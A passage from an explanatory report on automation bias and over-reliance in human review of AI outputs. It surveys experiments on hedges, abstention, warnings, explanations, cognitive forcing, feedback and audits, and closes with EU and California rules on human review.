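The agent also had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. TecnoAndroid reports that it was significant in a simpler analysis, but both tests looked only for an effect in the expected direction, which makes significance easier to reach. By then the analysts had a numerical result to compare with the board's target,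 so the agent's preference had less chance to influence them.

However, the agent may have affected the recommendation earlier, through the methods that produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations from the agent's randomly chosen preferences alone, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation. Exploratory results from 50 people often shrink in repeat studies, but the mechanism is plausible. An analyst who checks the final recommendation against the estimate may not notice that the agent helped decide what the estimate measured.

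The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed this. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory is unlikely to be the reason. They may have come to believe the arguments and so seen no need to mention the source.

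Working with the agent may have improved the analyses in other ways. Mediafax reports serious errors of method in 3 of the 50 analyses done with the agent and in 6 of the 11 done without it. The analyses done without it also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. But the people who worked without the agent had chosen to do so and were less experienced on average, so the agent may not have caused these differences.

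An influence that causes no error in any one analysis can still mislead someone who reads several of them. Suppose five teams face the same even choice between two methods. If they choose independently, the chance that all five pick the same one is about 6 per cent, so agreement would be fairly striking. If they all use a model with the same preference, and each team follows that preference 86 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 47 per cent. A reader who treated the five matching analyses as independent would be far too confident in the result.

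## Changing what the person is shown

A note that all five teams had used the same model would have warned the reader not to give too much weight to their agreement. Changes to what people see are attractive because an insurer can rewrite a screen without hiring anyone or changing anyone's targets.

Changing what people are shown could make them doubt right outputs as much as wrong ones. The reviewer with the thousand cases would then get fewer of them right than before.

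### Hedged wording

A chatbot's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. One way to address this is to add a *hedge*, a phrase that signals doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". Steyvers and colleagues found that people had much less confidence in answers that began with a hedge.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges also lead to better decisions. They asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. One of these groups saw no hedges, one saw a first-person hedge on half the answers ("I'm not sure, but it seems"), and one saw an impersonal hedge on half ("It's not clear, but it seems").

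| Group | Final answer matched the system's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges clearly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could be chance.

Because the system was right exactly half the time, these figures also give a rough idea of how people treated right and wrong answers:

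right answers accepted = agreement + accuracy − 50

wrong answers accepted = agreement − accuracy + 50

Without hedges, people accepted about 95 per cent of the right answers and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they accepted about 98 and 52 per cent. These percentages are approximate because the published figures are estimates from a statistical model, not raw averages. But they agree with the exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues, who attribute the gain in accuracy to people following fewer wrong answers.

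This result is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People couldn't have used the hedges to work out which answers to reject, but the hedges seem to have prompted them to check. People in the first-person group searched the internet themselves about 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of unhedged ones. They were about equally accurate on both kinds, which suggests that a few hedges made them more careful with all the answers.

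Checking worked well in this study because people could search the internet, and those with no AI got 74 per cent right that way. The best hedges therefore only restored accuracy to roughly what people achieved without the system. A loan officer who can't verify a hedged summary might gain nothing from the hedge. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

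Strong hedges can make people ignore an answer almost completely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 per cent of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 per cent of those that began "I am certain it's". If a system opened 100 answers with the first phrase and 60 were right, hardly anyone would benefit from those 60. Kim and colleagues' participants were much less sensitive to hedging and still agreed with over 70 per cent of hedged answers, perhaps because those answers came with details and links.

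Wording can convey different degrees of doubt. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people translated 14 phrases into probabilities, and they generally gave higher probabilities to more confident phrases. Making the phrases match the system's accuracy is harder. According to Kim and colleagues' review, language models' own expressions of confidence and doubt match their accuracy poorly.

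The choice of what to mark as uncertain also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on individual words agreed with the model more, and were more confident in their own answers, than people who saw it marked on relations. A reader who sees two words marked as doubtful in a paragraph might assume the unmarked ones have been verified, though this is a guess.

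Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance based on Kim and colleagues' study, recommends first-person hedges. It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with the people who will use the system. Most of the study's authors worked at Microsoft.

### Withholding the output

A system could give no answer when its confidence is very low, which researchers call *abstention*. This addresses the problem seen in the experiments on film questions, where people who were shown an AI answer almost never admitted that they didn't know.

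If a reviewer follows every score she receives, abstention helps only when she is more accurate than the system on the cases it withholds. Suppose the system in the thousand cases withholds its 100 least certain scores, of which 60 would have been right. Of the 900 scores it still shows, 840 are right. If she gets 80 of the withheld cases right by herself, she makes 920 correct decisions, compared with 900 if she had followed the score in every case. If those cases are hard for her too and she gets only 55 right, she makes 895.

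She may also respond differently to the scores she still receives. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Everyone answered first and then saw the AI system's response. The system always gave advice to one group, but for the other it twice replied "No advice available", at random points in the middle of the session. The researchers compared how often the two groups took its advice on the last two decisions, when everyone received some.

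The people who rated their own financial skills most highly followed the advice in 53 per cent of responses if the system had sometimes been silent, compared with 38 per cent if it had always advised. For everyone else, the figures were 68 and 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts who always got advice followed it less and less as the session went on, although it was never bad. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that these experts grew tired of evaluating it, and self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the system was sometimes silent. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort explains only about 2 percentage points of the increase in advice-following.

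This is evidence that abstention can reduce under-reliance, but it doesn't show how abstention affects over-reliance, because the system never gave wrong advice. If abstention makes experts more willing to follow the remaining scores, they may also accept more of the 60 wrong ones. Leaving the score blank could also mislead people, since Skitka's students took their aid's silence as a sign that all was well. A system that abstains should therefore show that it has no score.

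### Warnings about errors

People tend to think well of software they have never seen fail. Warning them that the system as a whole is fallible addresses this, but it doesn't cast doubt on any particular output.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue by whether they contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI system labelled 60 images and got ten wrong, all with the same narrow 60–40 majority. In the first experiment, some participants read beforehand that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, and others that 80 per cent were correct. In the other two, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

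| Experiment | Participants | Errors without a warning | Errors with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: percentages | 175 | 29% | 13% ("20% wrong"), 20% ("80% correct") |
| 2: general warning | 198 | 30% | 17% |
| 3: general warning | 243 | 35% | 32% |

The error rates are for the ten images that the system got wrong. In the third experiment, a group without the AI made errors on only 4 per cent of the same images, so most of these errors were over-reliance in the strict sense.

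The first two experiments were encouraging, but the third was less so. Telling people "20% wrong" worked better than giving them no information, though the difference was reliable only in the second half of the images. The equivalent "80% correct" did not clearly help. The third experiment repeated the second with the same general warning and found no reliable benefit while the system was on. Averaged over the second and third experiments, warned people made errors on about 24 per cent of these images and unwarned people on about 32 per cent. The warning therefore probably has a modest benefit, much smaller than the harm.

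The warnings barely changed people's errors on images that the system labelled correctly. But the task was easy enough that someone who ignored the system completely would still have classified most of those images correctly. Unnecessary distrust could therefore add few errors, so this result is only limited evidence that such warnings are harmless.

The warning in the third experiment may have helped more after the system was switched off. People who had used the system without a warning then misclassified 24 per cent of the images it used to get wrong, compared with 15 per cent for people who had been warned and 6 per cent for people who had never used it.

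People soon find out that a system makes mistakes, so a general warning adds little. In the third experiment, over 80 per cent of both AI groups said they had noticed mistakes. In the first, people without any information guessed that the system was wrong 22 per cent of the time, slightly more than the true 17 per cent, yet they followed it more than any other group did. They needed to know which images to check more carefully. They could have learned this from a warning that the system often mislabels images with a narrow majority, but Vicente and Matute didn't test such a warning.

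### Explanations

Explanations could show why the system gave a particular output, which a general warning can't do. If the system relied on something irrelevant, the person might notice and reject the output.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants saw predictions from a real model, but the researchers had altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. For 102 participants, the screen also showed which features of the car had most influenced the prediction.

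Across both groups, people switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one about once in the twelve cars, on average, and corrected a wrong answer about 0.6 times. The published correlations imply about 1.1 switches from right to wrong per person with explanations and 0.8 without. With 200 people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper's main claim comes from a statistical model of how people's impressions of the AI system relate to what they did. People who found its reasoning clear had more faith in its competence and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more negative consultations. Apart from these two routes, perceived clarity went with fewer. On the scale of the statistical model, the three effects add up as follows:

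−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (trust in competence) + 0.217 (shifted responsibility) = 0.173

So the harm outweighed the benefit. The effect that came through responsibility resembles what Wiles and colleagues found among managers who reviewed the work of an AI "employee".

The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that explanations cause over-reliance. The researchers randomly chose who saw explanations, but not who found the system clear, and people who trust software may be quicker to say they understand it. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so those who had followed the model a lot may have rated it more highly to justify themselves. Showing explanations raised perceived clarity by only 0.192 on the same scale, so the effect of explanations on negative consultations through perceived clarity is very small, at about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173).

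Overall, perceived clarity was also related to good switches about as strongly as to bad ones (0.174 and 0.173), so people who found the system clear deferred to it more whether it was right or wrong. Matschak and colleagues emphasise, though, that trust and shifted responsibility significantly predicted only the bad switches.

Other research gives little reason to expect explanations in general to help much. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer, and so give people unjustified confidence.

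The mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' studies are the best counterexample, because a highlighted route that ran through a wall proved the suggestion wrong. Explanations probably help when they make an answer easier to check. If a fraud system lists a new policy and a high amount as its reasons for flagging a claim, the handler can confirm both and still not know whether the claim is fraudulent. But if the listed reason is that the repair bill is dated before the accident, she can check the date on the bill.

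### Redesigning "High risk: 72.5%"

The insurer's screen could give the handler much more to work with than a label and a percentage:

> Of the 40 most similar past claims, 29 were fraudulent. The underlying fraud rate is probably between 59 and 86 in 100. The system did not use the claimant's letters, the doctor's report or any receipts. We investigate claims that score 70 or more.

The range alone gives the handler no reason to pay the claim, since 72.5 per cent is still the best estimate. The number of past claims, which the old screen left out, is more useful because she can use it to judge how much weight to give other evidence. Suppose her office has records of 60 similar claims that the system never used, and 20 of them were fraudulent. Adding the system's 40 claims gives 49 frauds in 100, which is well below the cut-off. If the system's 72.5 per cent had come from 4,000 claims, the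 combined rate would still be 72 per cent.

She can use the list of missing information to see where she can add something. Suppose she finds a genuine receipt, and 60 per cent of honest claimants have one but only 15 per cent of fraudulent claimants do. Of 1,000 claims with this score, about 725 are fraudulent and 275 honest. About 109 of the fraudulent claimants and 165 of the honest ones would have a receipt, so the claim she is reviewing now has roughly a 40 per cent chance of being fraudulent. But if the system had already taken the receipt into account, she would be counting it twice.

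| Change | What it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the decimal place | False precision | Witteman and colleagues found that decimals made a risk figure no more believable, so the benefit is probably small |
| Give the number of past claims | The same figure can rest on very different amounts of data | A reasonable guess |
| Show the range | False precision | Indirect, from other ways of showing uncertainty |
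| List what the system hasn't read | People don't know what they can add | A reasonable guess |
| Replace "High risk" with the cut-off | The label hides how close the claim is to the line | A reasonable guess, with some evidence against giving more detail |

The indirect evidence for ranges comes from studies in Kim and colleagues' review. Prabhudesai and colleagues showed people a system's uncertainty about house prices as a quantile dot plot, in which each dot stands for an equal share of the possible outcomes. This made them slow down and think more analytically. Bansal and colleagues found that showing a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance on other tasks. But Kim and colleagues warn that even experts often misread numbers and graphs of uncertainty. A handler could take "59 to 86" to mean that the score is no better than a guess, and start ignoring correct scores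 as well as wrong ones.

Showing people more detail can also be worse than showing them less, as it was for Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, who had no useful information of their own. The redesigned screen should therefore help most in offices where the file often contains something the system missed. Nobody appears to have tested the whole screen. An insurer could do so by giving it to a random half of its handlers and counting how many right and wrong scores each group accepted.

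### When nobody has time to read the screen

Even a perfectly calibrated score only helps if people treat different scores differently. Of 100 claims with a calibrated fraud score of 72 per cent, about 28 are honest, compared with about two of 100 claims with a score of 98 per cent. A handler with time to spare would concentrate her checks on the first group. If she has no time and sends every claim above 70 per cent to the investigators, she refers the same 30 or so honest claims as she would if both groups were labelled "High risk".

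The new screen also takes time to read. The handler already spends her full eight hours on 60 claims, at eight minutes each. If the screen adds 20 seconds of reading per claim, she loses 20 minutes a day, enough time for two and a half claims. Following up the letters it mentions would take another 20 minutes per claim. She will probably learn to look for the number and skip the rest.

The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment prompted people to look further, much as a good display should. People in one group spent about 2.2 minutes on answers with impersonal hedges and 1.8 minutes on answers without them. People working under a strict quota could not have spent the extra 23 seconds.

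Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. At four words a second, that is enough time to read about five words, which is too few for a notice explaining what the system has not read.

The insurer could shorten the screen for most claims and show the full version only when the range crosses the cut-off. This claim would get the full version, but one with the same score based on 4,000 past claims would not, because its range would be about 71 to 74. This seems sensible but is also untested, and the reading time it saved would not be enough for anyone to open the file. A better screen would not have helped the naviHealth case managers much either, because they already knew why they disagreed with the predictions and risked discipline if they missed the target.

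## Changing how and when the person decides

A clearer screen can't help people who have no time to read it, or who expect trouble if they act on it. An employer can instead change the procedure, for example by hiding the score until the person has given an answer. It can also change the job's quotas, rewards and penalties. Legislators can make some of these changes compulsory.

### Making people think first

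*Cognitive forcing* is a step that makes people think about a case before they can accept the system's output. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to propose an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes the best-known test with an AI system. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that had a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons for it. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

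Some screens showed the suggestion immediately. On others, participants had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
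| Got the whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance in the choice of ingredient, but participants with a forcing step did no better overall. The published averages imply that their gains and losses nearly cancelled out. They gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong. On the other three quarters they lost about 5 points, picking the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe this loss in their account of the experiment. Participants with a forcing step had become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but the AI was right so often that this hardly changed their total.

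The effect was also weaker for the full decision. When the AI was wrong, participants copied its whole swap 30 per cent of the time without forcing and 26 per cent of the time with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants by *need for cognition*, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing cut the share who picked the AI's wrong ingredient from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the rest, the share fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. But the two reductions differ by only 7 points, which could easily be chance, judging by the published standard errors. Both groups also became significantly better at finding the right ingredient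 when the AI was wrong.

Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who enjoyed thinking trusted these systems less and were less keen to use them, although they seemed to gain the most. The other participants did not share this dislike. If an employer let staff choose their own procedure, the people whom forcing helps most might therefore be the first to switch it off.

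### Deciding before seeing the score

The three forcing steps worked about equally well in that experiment, so it doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. But answering first has the most obvious appeal for an office because it gives people an answer to fall back on and leaves a record of what they thought before they saw the score.

Other results are mixed. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people treating sick aliens followed fewer poor recommendations when they answered first. In Green and Chen's (2019) experiment, people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. However, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes the gain as marginal.

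Fogliato and colleagues tested the same idea on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a company that runs pet-care services. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI system's output alongside the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the output and could revise them.

Those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5 per cent of those that differed from the AI's. They may have been attached to their first answers. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and tend to feel more regret when they do, even if the change improves the outcome. The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

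But the radiologists may have had good reasons not to change their minds. Only about half of the findings that the AI marked as present were really there, according to the majority view of an earlier panel of experts. When the AI marked something that a radiologist had looked for and not found, the AI may well have been wrong. The low rate of revision could therefore reflect either stubbornness or sound judgement.

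The accuracy figures suggest that radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were less likely to follow it, both when it was wrong and when it was right. On findings that experts usually agree about, they were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for radiologists who saw its output from the start. When the AI was right, they were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 96. Both differences are small and uncertain. If they were real, answering first would still lower overall accuracy with a system as accurate as this one, which was right on 94 per cent of all findings. Per 1,000 findings, the radiologists would give about two more right answers where the AI was wrong and about 19 fewer where it was right.

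The order mattered less for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI marked one of these, radiologists agreed with it 67 per cent of the time if they saw the mark at once and 65 per cent if they answered first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have looked more carefully for dangerous conditions whatever the procedure, so making them answer first would have made little difference.

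### When the first answer doesn't last

The radiologists kept their first answers even when the AI disagreed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found the opposite among lay people. Their 150 participants read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the chance that the defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. A fictional AI system also gave a rating, which contradicted the witnesses in the last case.

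When the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2 per cent of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who judged after seeing it. But when the people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2 per cent gave the right answer, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group at the same step. That last difference could be due to chance.

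Only 25 of the 150 people across the two groups adopted the wrong rating outright, which suggests that many of the others moved to "medium". A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result. People's first judgements were more accurate when they had not yet seen the AI's mistake, but this advantage had disappeared by the time they responded to the mistake.

The two studies' results may differ because radiologists have more reason to trust their own reading than lay people have to trust their view of a crime. The way the second step was presented could matter too. The radiologists returned to their own list of findings and could alter it, so doing nothing meant keeping their answer. Agudo and colleagues' participants saw the AI's rating with two buttons, "confirm" and "modify", so the easiest response was to confirm the AI's answer. An office that asks staff to judge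 first should probably make that first judgement the default.

Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest that a person decide, the system offer a second opinion, and another person settle any disagreement. The reviewer's decision and the score differ in 260 of the thousand cases, so the second person would have to reopen about a quarter of the files.

Even without a second reviewer, forcing people to think before they accept a score can slow the work. A 30-second wait on each of 60 claims takes up half an hour of a handler's day, enough time for nearly four more claims. Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to be slower when they answered first, but the groups with and without this step both averaged about 190 seconds per image. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

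People may also resent having to answer before they see the AI's response. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants who had to write their own response first found this too demanding, and the step did not limit the damage from the AI's errors. They relied on the AI more when they didn't have to write first. The paper explains this as compensation for the extra effort, but the step may have just reduced their use of good and bad AI text alike.

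The same paper recommends forcing people to think only when the AI is not highly confident. This would save time, but it depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. Otherwise, people would not have to think about its most confident errors. People can also learn to click through a forcing step that appears too often. *Who Does What?* cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

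### Pay and immediate feedback

A forcing step makes people put in effort but gives them no reason to use it well. Shaw and Nave tried to provide a reason in Study 3. As in their study of deadlines, 450 participants solved problems with tempting wrong answers and could consult a chatbot that was sometimes faulty. For 238 of them, each right answer earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and they saw after every problem whether they had been right. The other 212 got no bonus and no feedback.

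| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected faulty advice, once they had asked for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed accurate advice, once they had asked for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Right answers, chatbot faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers, chatbot accurate | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers on the problem without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Unlike the forcing steps, this package made people less likely to accept wrong advice without making them less likely to accept right advice. It is the clearest success among the remedies covered so far, but people still followed about 58 per cent of the wrong answers they asked for.

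People with the bonus and feedback also did much better on the problem they had to solve alone, so some of the improvement had little to do with the chatbot. They may have rejected more faulty advice because they were solving more of the problems themselves. Their accuracy was about 19 points lower with a faulty chatbot than on the problem they solved alone, and the other group's was about 12 points lower. These comparisons are rough because each person had only one problem without the chatbot, but they give no sign that the bonus and feedback made a faulty chatbot less harmful.

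Shaw and Nave varied pay and feedback together, so their results don't show which one worked. Marcoccia and colleagues found that small payments did little, which might suggest that feedback matters more. But the payments may have done little because participants couldn't check the advice, whereas people can usually solve Shaw and Nave's puzzles, such as the one about a bat and a ball, if they think for long enough.

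People also learn faster from feedback when mistakes are common. If a chatbot is wrong half of the time, a user who finds out whether each answer was right will see the first mistake after two answers on average. If an insurer's score is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, a claims handler who gets the same feedback will see the first mistake after 20 claims on average, and will need many more to learn which kinds of claims the score gets wrong.

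### When results arrive late or never

Few offices can tell people within seconds whether they were right. A borrower may take three years to default, and by then the loan officer may have moved to another branch. If an applicant is refused, the office never learns whether they would have repaid the loan.

The feedback people get on their decisions can be one-sided. A claims handler who sends a claim to the investigators eventually learns whether it was fraudulent, but if she pays it, she usually hears nothing more. She will therefore discover honest claims that the system scored too high, but not frauds that it scored too low. Over time, she could become sceptical of high scores and complacent about low ones, even if the system makes both mistakes equally often.

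People also learn little from a single result about whether their decision was sensible. Even a well-calibrated system gives some honest claimants high scores, so finding one such claimant doesn't prove that the handler should have ignored the score. By contrast, Shaw and Nave's puzzles each had one right answer, so people could tell from every result whether their reasoning had worked.

An insurer can create some of the missing feedback by investigating a small random sample of the claims it would normally pay. Similarly, a lender can approve a few applicants it would normally refuse, though this means accepting some bad loans. When the true outcome takes years to emerge, a panel of experienced colleagues could review a sample of files within a week. The panel's opinion is a poor substitute for the true outcome, but the handler gets it while they still remember the claim.

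### Caseloads and protection for overrides

None of this helps if the handler has no time to act on what she learns. Cutting her quota from 60 claims a day to 40 would leave time for careful checks, but the insurer would need 50% more handlers to process the same number of claims. Handlers would also need a reason to use the extra time for checking, because having more time doesn't guarantee that they will think more. In Shaw and Nave's second study, people with no time limit who asked for an answer and got a faulty one still followed it about three quarters of the time.

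Employers often make it harder to disagree with a score. RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia, estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials who want to change a prisoner's risk level need a second person to validate the change, and they disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time. The validation may well prevent some careless overrides, but it also gives busy officials a reason to leave a level they doubt unchanged.

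A fairer rule would require reasons for some acceptances as well as for overrides. If the handler must explain every override but no acceptances, accepting the score is always less work. Asking her to explain a random tenth of her acceptances would reduce that advantage without adding much work. The reasons would have to cite something in the file, or people would soon settle on a stock phrase like the Kentucky judges' "flight risk".

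An employer could also promise not to hold a reasoned override against anyone, even if it turns out badly, and to judge it by what the file showed at the time. A handler who thinks a score has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong would then have less reason to fear blame for overriding it. But the promise would do little alongside a target like naviHealth's, which penalised departures from nH Predict's estimates however good the reasons were.

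Protecting people who override a score also protects those who do it badly. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An employer that makes overriding safe therefore needs a way to check whether the overrides are good.

### Planted errors

Airport security faces an extreme version of this problem, since almost none of the bags that staff examine contain a weapon. Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss a target. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

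Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener has to spot it without knowing which threats are fake. Afterwards, the software shows that the threat was fake, whether or not the screener caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get immediate feedback, and the airport can measure how often each screener misses a threat.

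An insurer could do the same by slipping old claims whose outcomes it already knows into a handler's queue, some of them with wrong scores. It would also need to include some with correct scores, because otherwise a handler who rejected every score would appear to have a perfect record.

Planted errors take a while to give useful results. If a handler catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. At one planted error a day, a month is long enough to spot a handler who never opens a file, but too short to rank two competent ones. Ranking them would take a hundred or more planted errors.

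Planted errors work only if they resemble the system's real ones. A handler who learns that fake claims always have an impossible date will catch every fake without catching more real mistakes. A fake claim also takes as long to process as a real one, and the insurer must ensure that no planted score affects a customer. Staff may see the exercise as a trap, particularly if managers use the results for discipline rather than training.

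Baggage screening also differs from office work because a gun is visible in the image to anyone who looks carefully, whereas the letter that contradicts a fraud score may take 20 minutes to find. Planting errors in the queue of a handler with a quota of 60 would therefore mostly measure how little time she has to search.

### Override targets and audits

A manager worried about over-reliance might set a target for overrides. In the thousand cases, someone who always picked the better answer would override the score 80 times, so a target of 8 per cent looks reasonable.

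But a reviewer can meet the target without opening a file, by reversing the score on 80 cases chosen at random. On average, 72 of those scores were right and 8 were wrong, so her correct decisions fall from 900 to 836. A reviewer who reads the files but reverses 80 of the 260 scores she disagrees with, chosen at random, corrects about 25 errors and introduces about 55, which leaves her with roughly 870 correct decisions. On the manager's report, both look the same as the perfect reviewer, who gets 980 right.

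A target for overrides also encourages people to choose the ones least likely to cause them trouble. A handler who is two overrides short of the target on Friday afternoon can reverse the scores on two small claims that nobody will appeal. A limit on overrides has the same flaw.

An audit of override quality would show the difference between the random reviewer and the perfect one. The employer would sample both overrides and acceptances, and ask experienced people to decide each case without seeing the score or the reviewer's decision. In a sample of 50 overrides from each reviewer, the random reviewer would have been right on about 5 and the perfect reviewer on all 50. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides do more good than harm when more than half of them are right.

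Acceptances need auditing too, because the wrong scores that a reviewer let through don't appear among the overrides. These errors are harder to find. The perfect reviewer leaves only 20 wrong answers among 920 acceptances, so an auditor who sampled 50 acceptances would find about one. If reviewers record an answer before they see the score, the auditor can concentrate on the cases where they disagreed with the score and then accepted it. Auditors also need time, and they may share the reviewers' blind spots.

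### Rules on human review

Laws increasingly require a person to review automated outputs, and the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including those used to assess creditworthiness, sort job applications and judge eligibility for public benefits. A score for fraud in car-insurance claims appears to fall outside this category. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

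Making people aware that automated aids can be wrong may protect them only weakly. General warnings that AI systems make mistakes had at best a modest effect in Vicente and Matute's experiments. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow an aid's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce. It also found that two people working together made as many of these errors as one person alone. This casts some doubt on another part of Article 14, which requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

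The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not set a maximum caseload or the share of errors reviewers should catch, so a lot will depend on how regulators interpret "effectively".

Nobody will find out soon, because the duties for high-risk systems, originally due to start applying in August 2026, have been delayed. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports the new dates.

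European data-protection law limits decisions based solely on automated processing. For years, banks seemed able to avoid these limits by having an employee sign the refusal. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision.

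The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. If only the bank's own decision counted, applicants could not have obtained an explanation of their score, because the bank had never seen the calculation.

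The judgment makes deference legally important, since the weight bank staff give a score can now determine the duties of the company that calculates it. But reliance is hard to prove, because a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show that staff relied on it. A bank that wanted to show it didn't draw strongly on scores might also be tempted to produce some overrides, which it could do by setting an override target, without improving its decisions. Where the rule against automated decisions applies, one safeguard is a right to human intervention, which helps applicants only if the second person does more than look at the same number.

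California has a narrower law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025. It covers health insurers that use software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also can't base its conclusion solely on data about groups of other patients.

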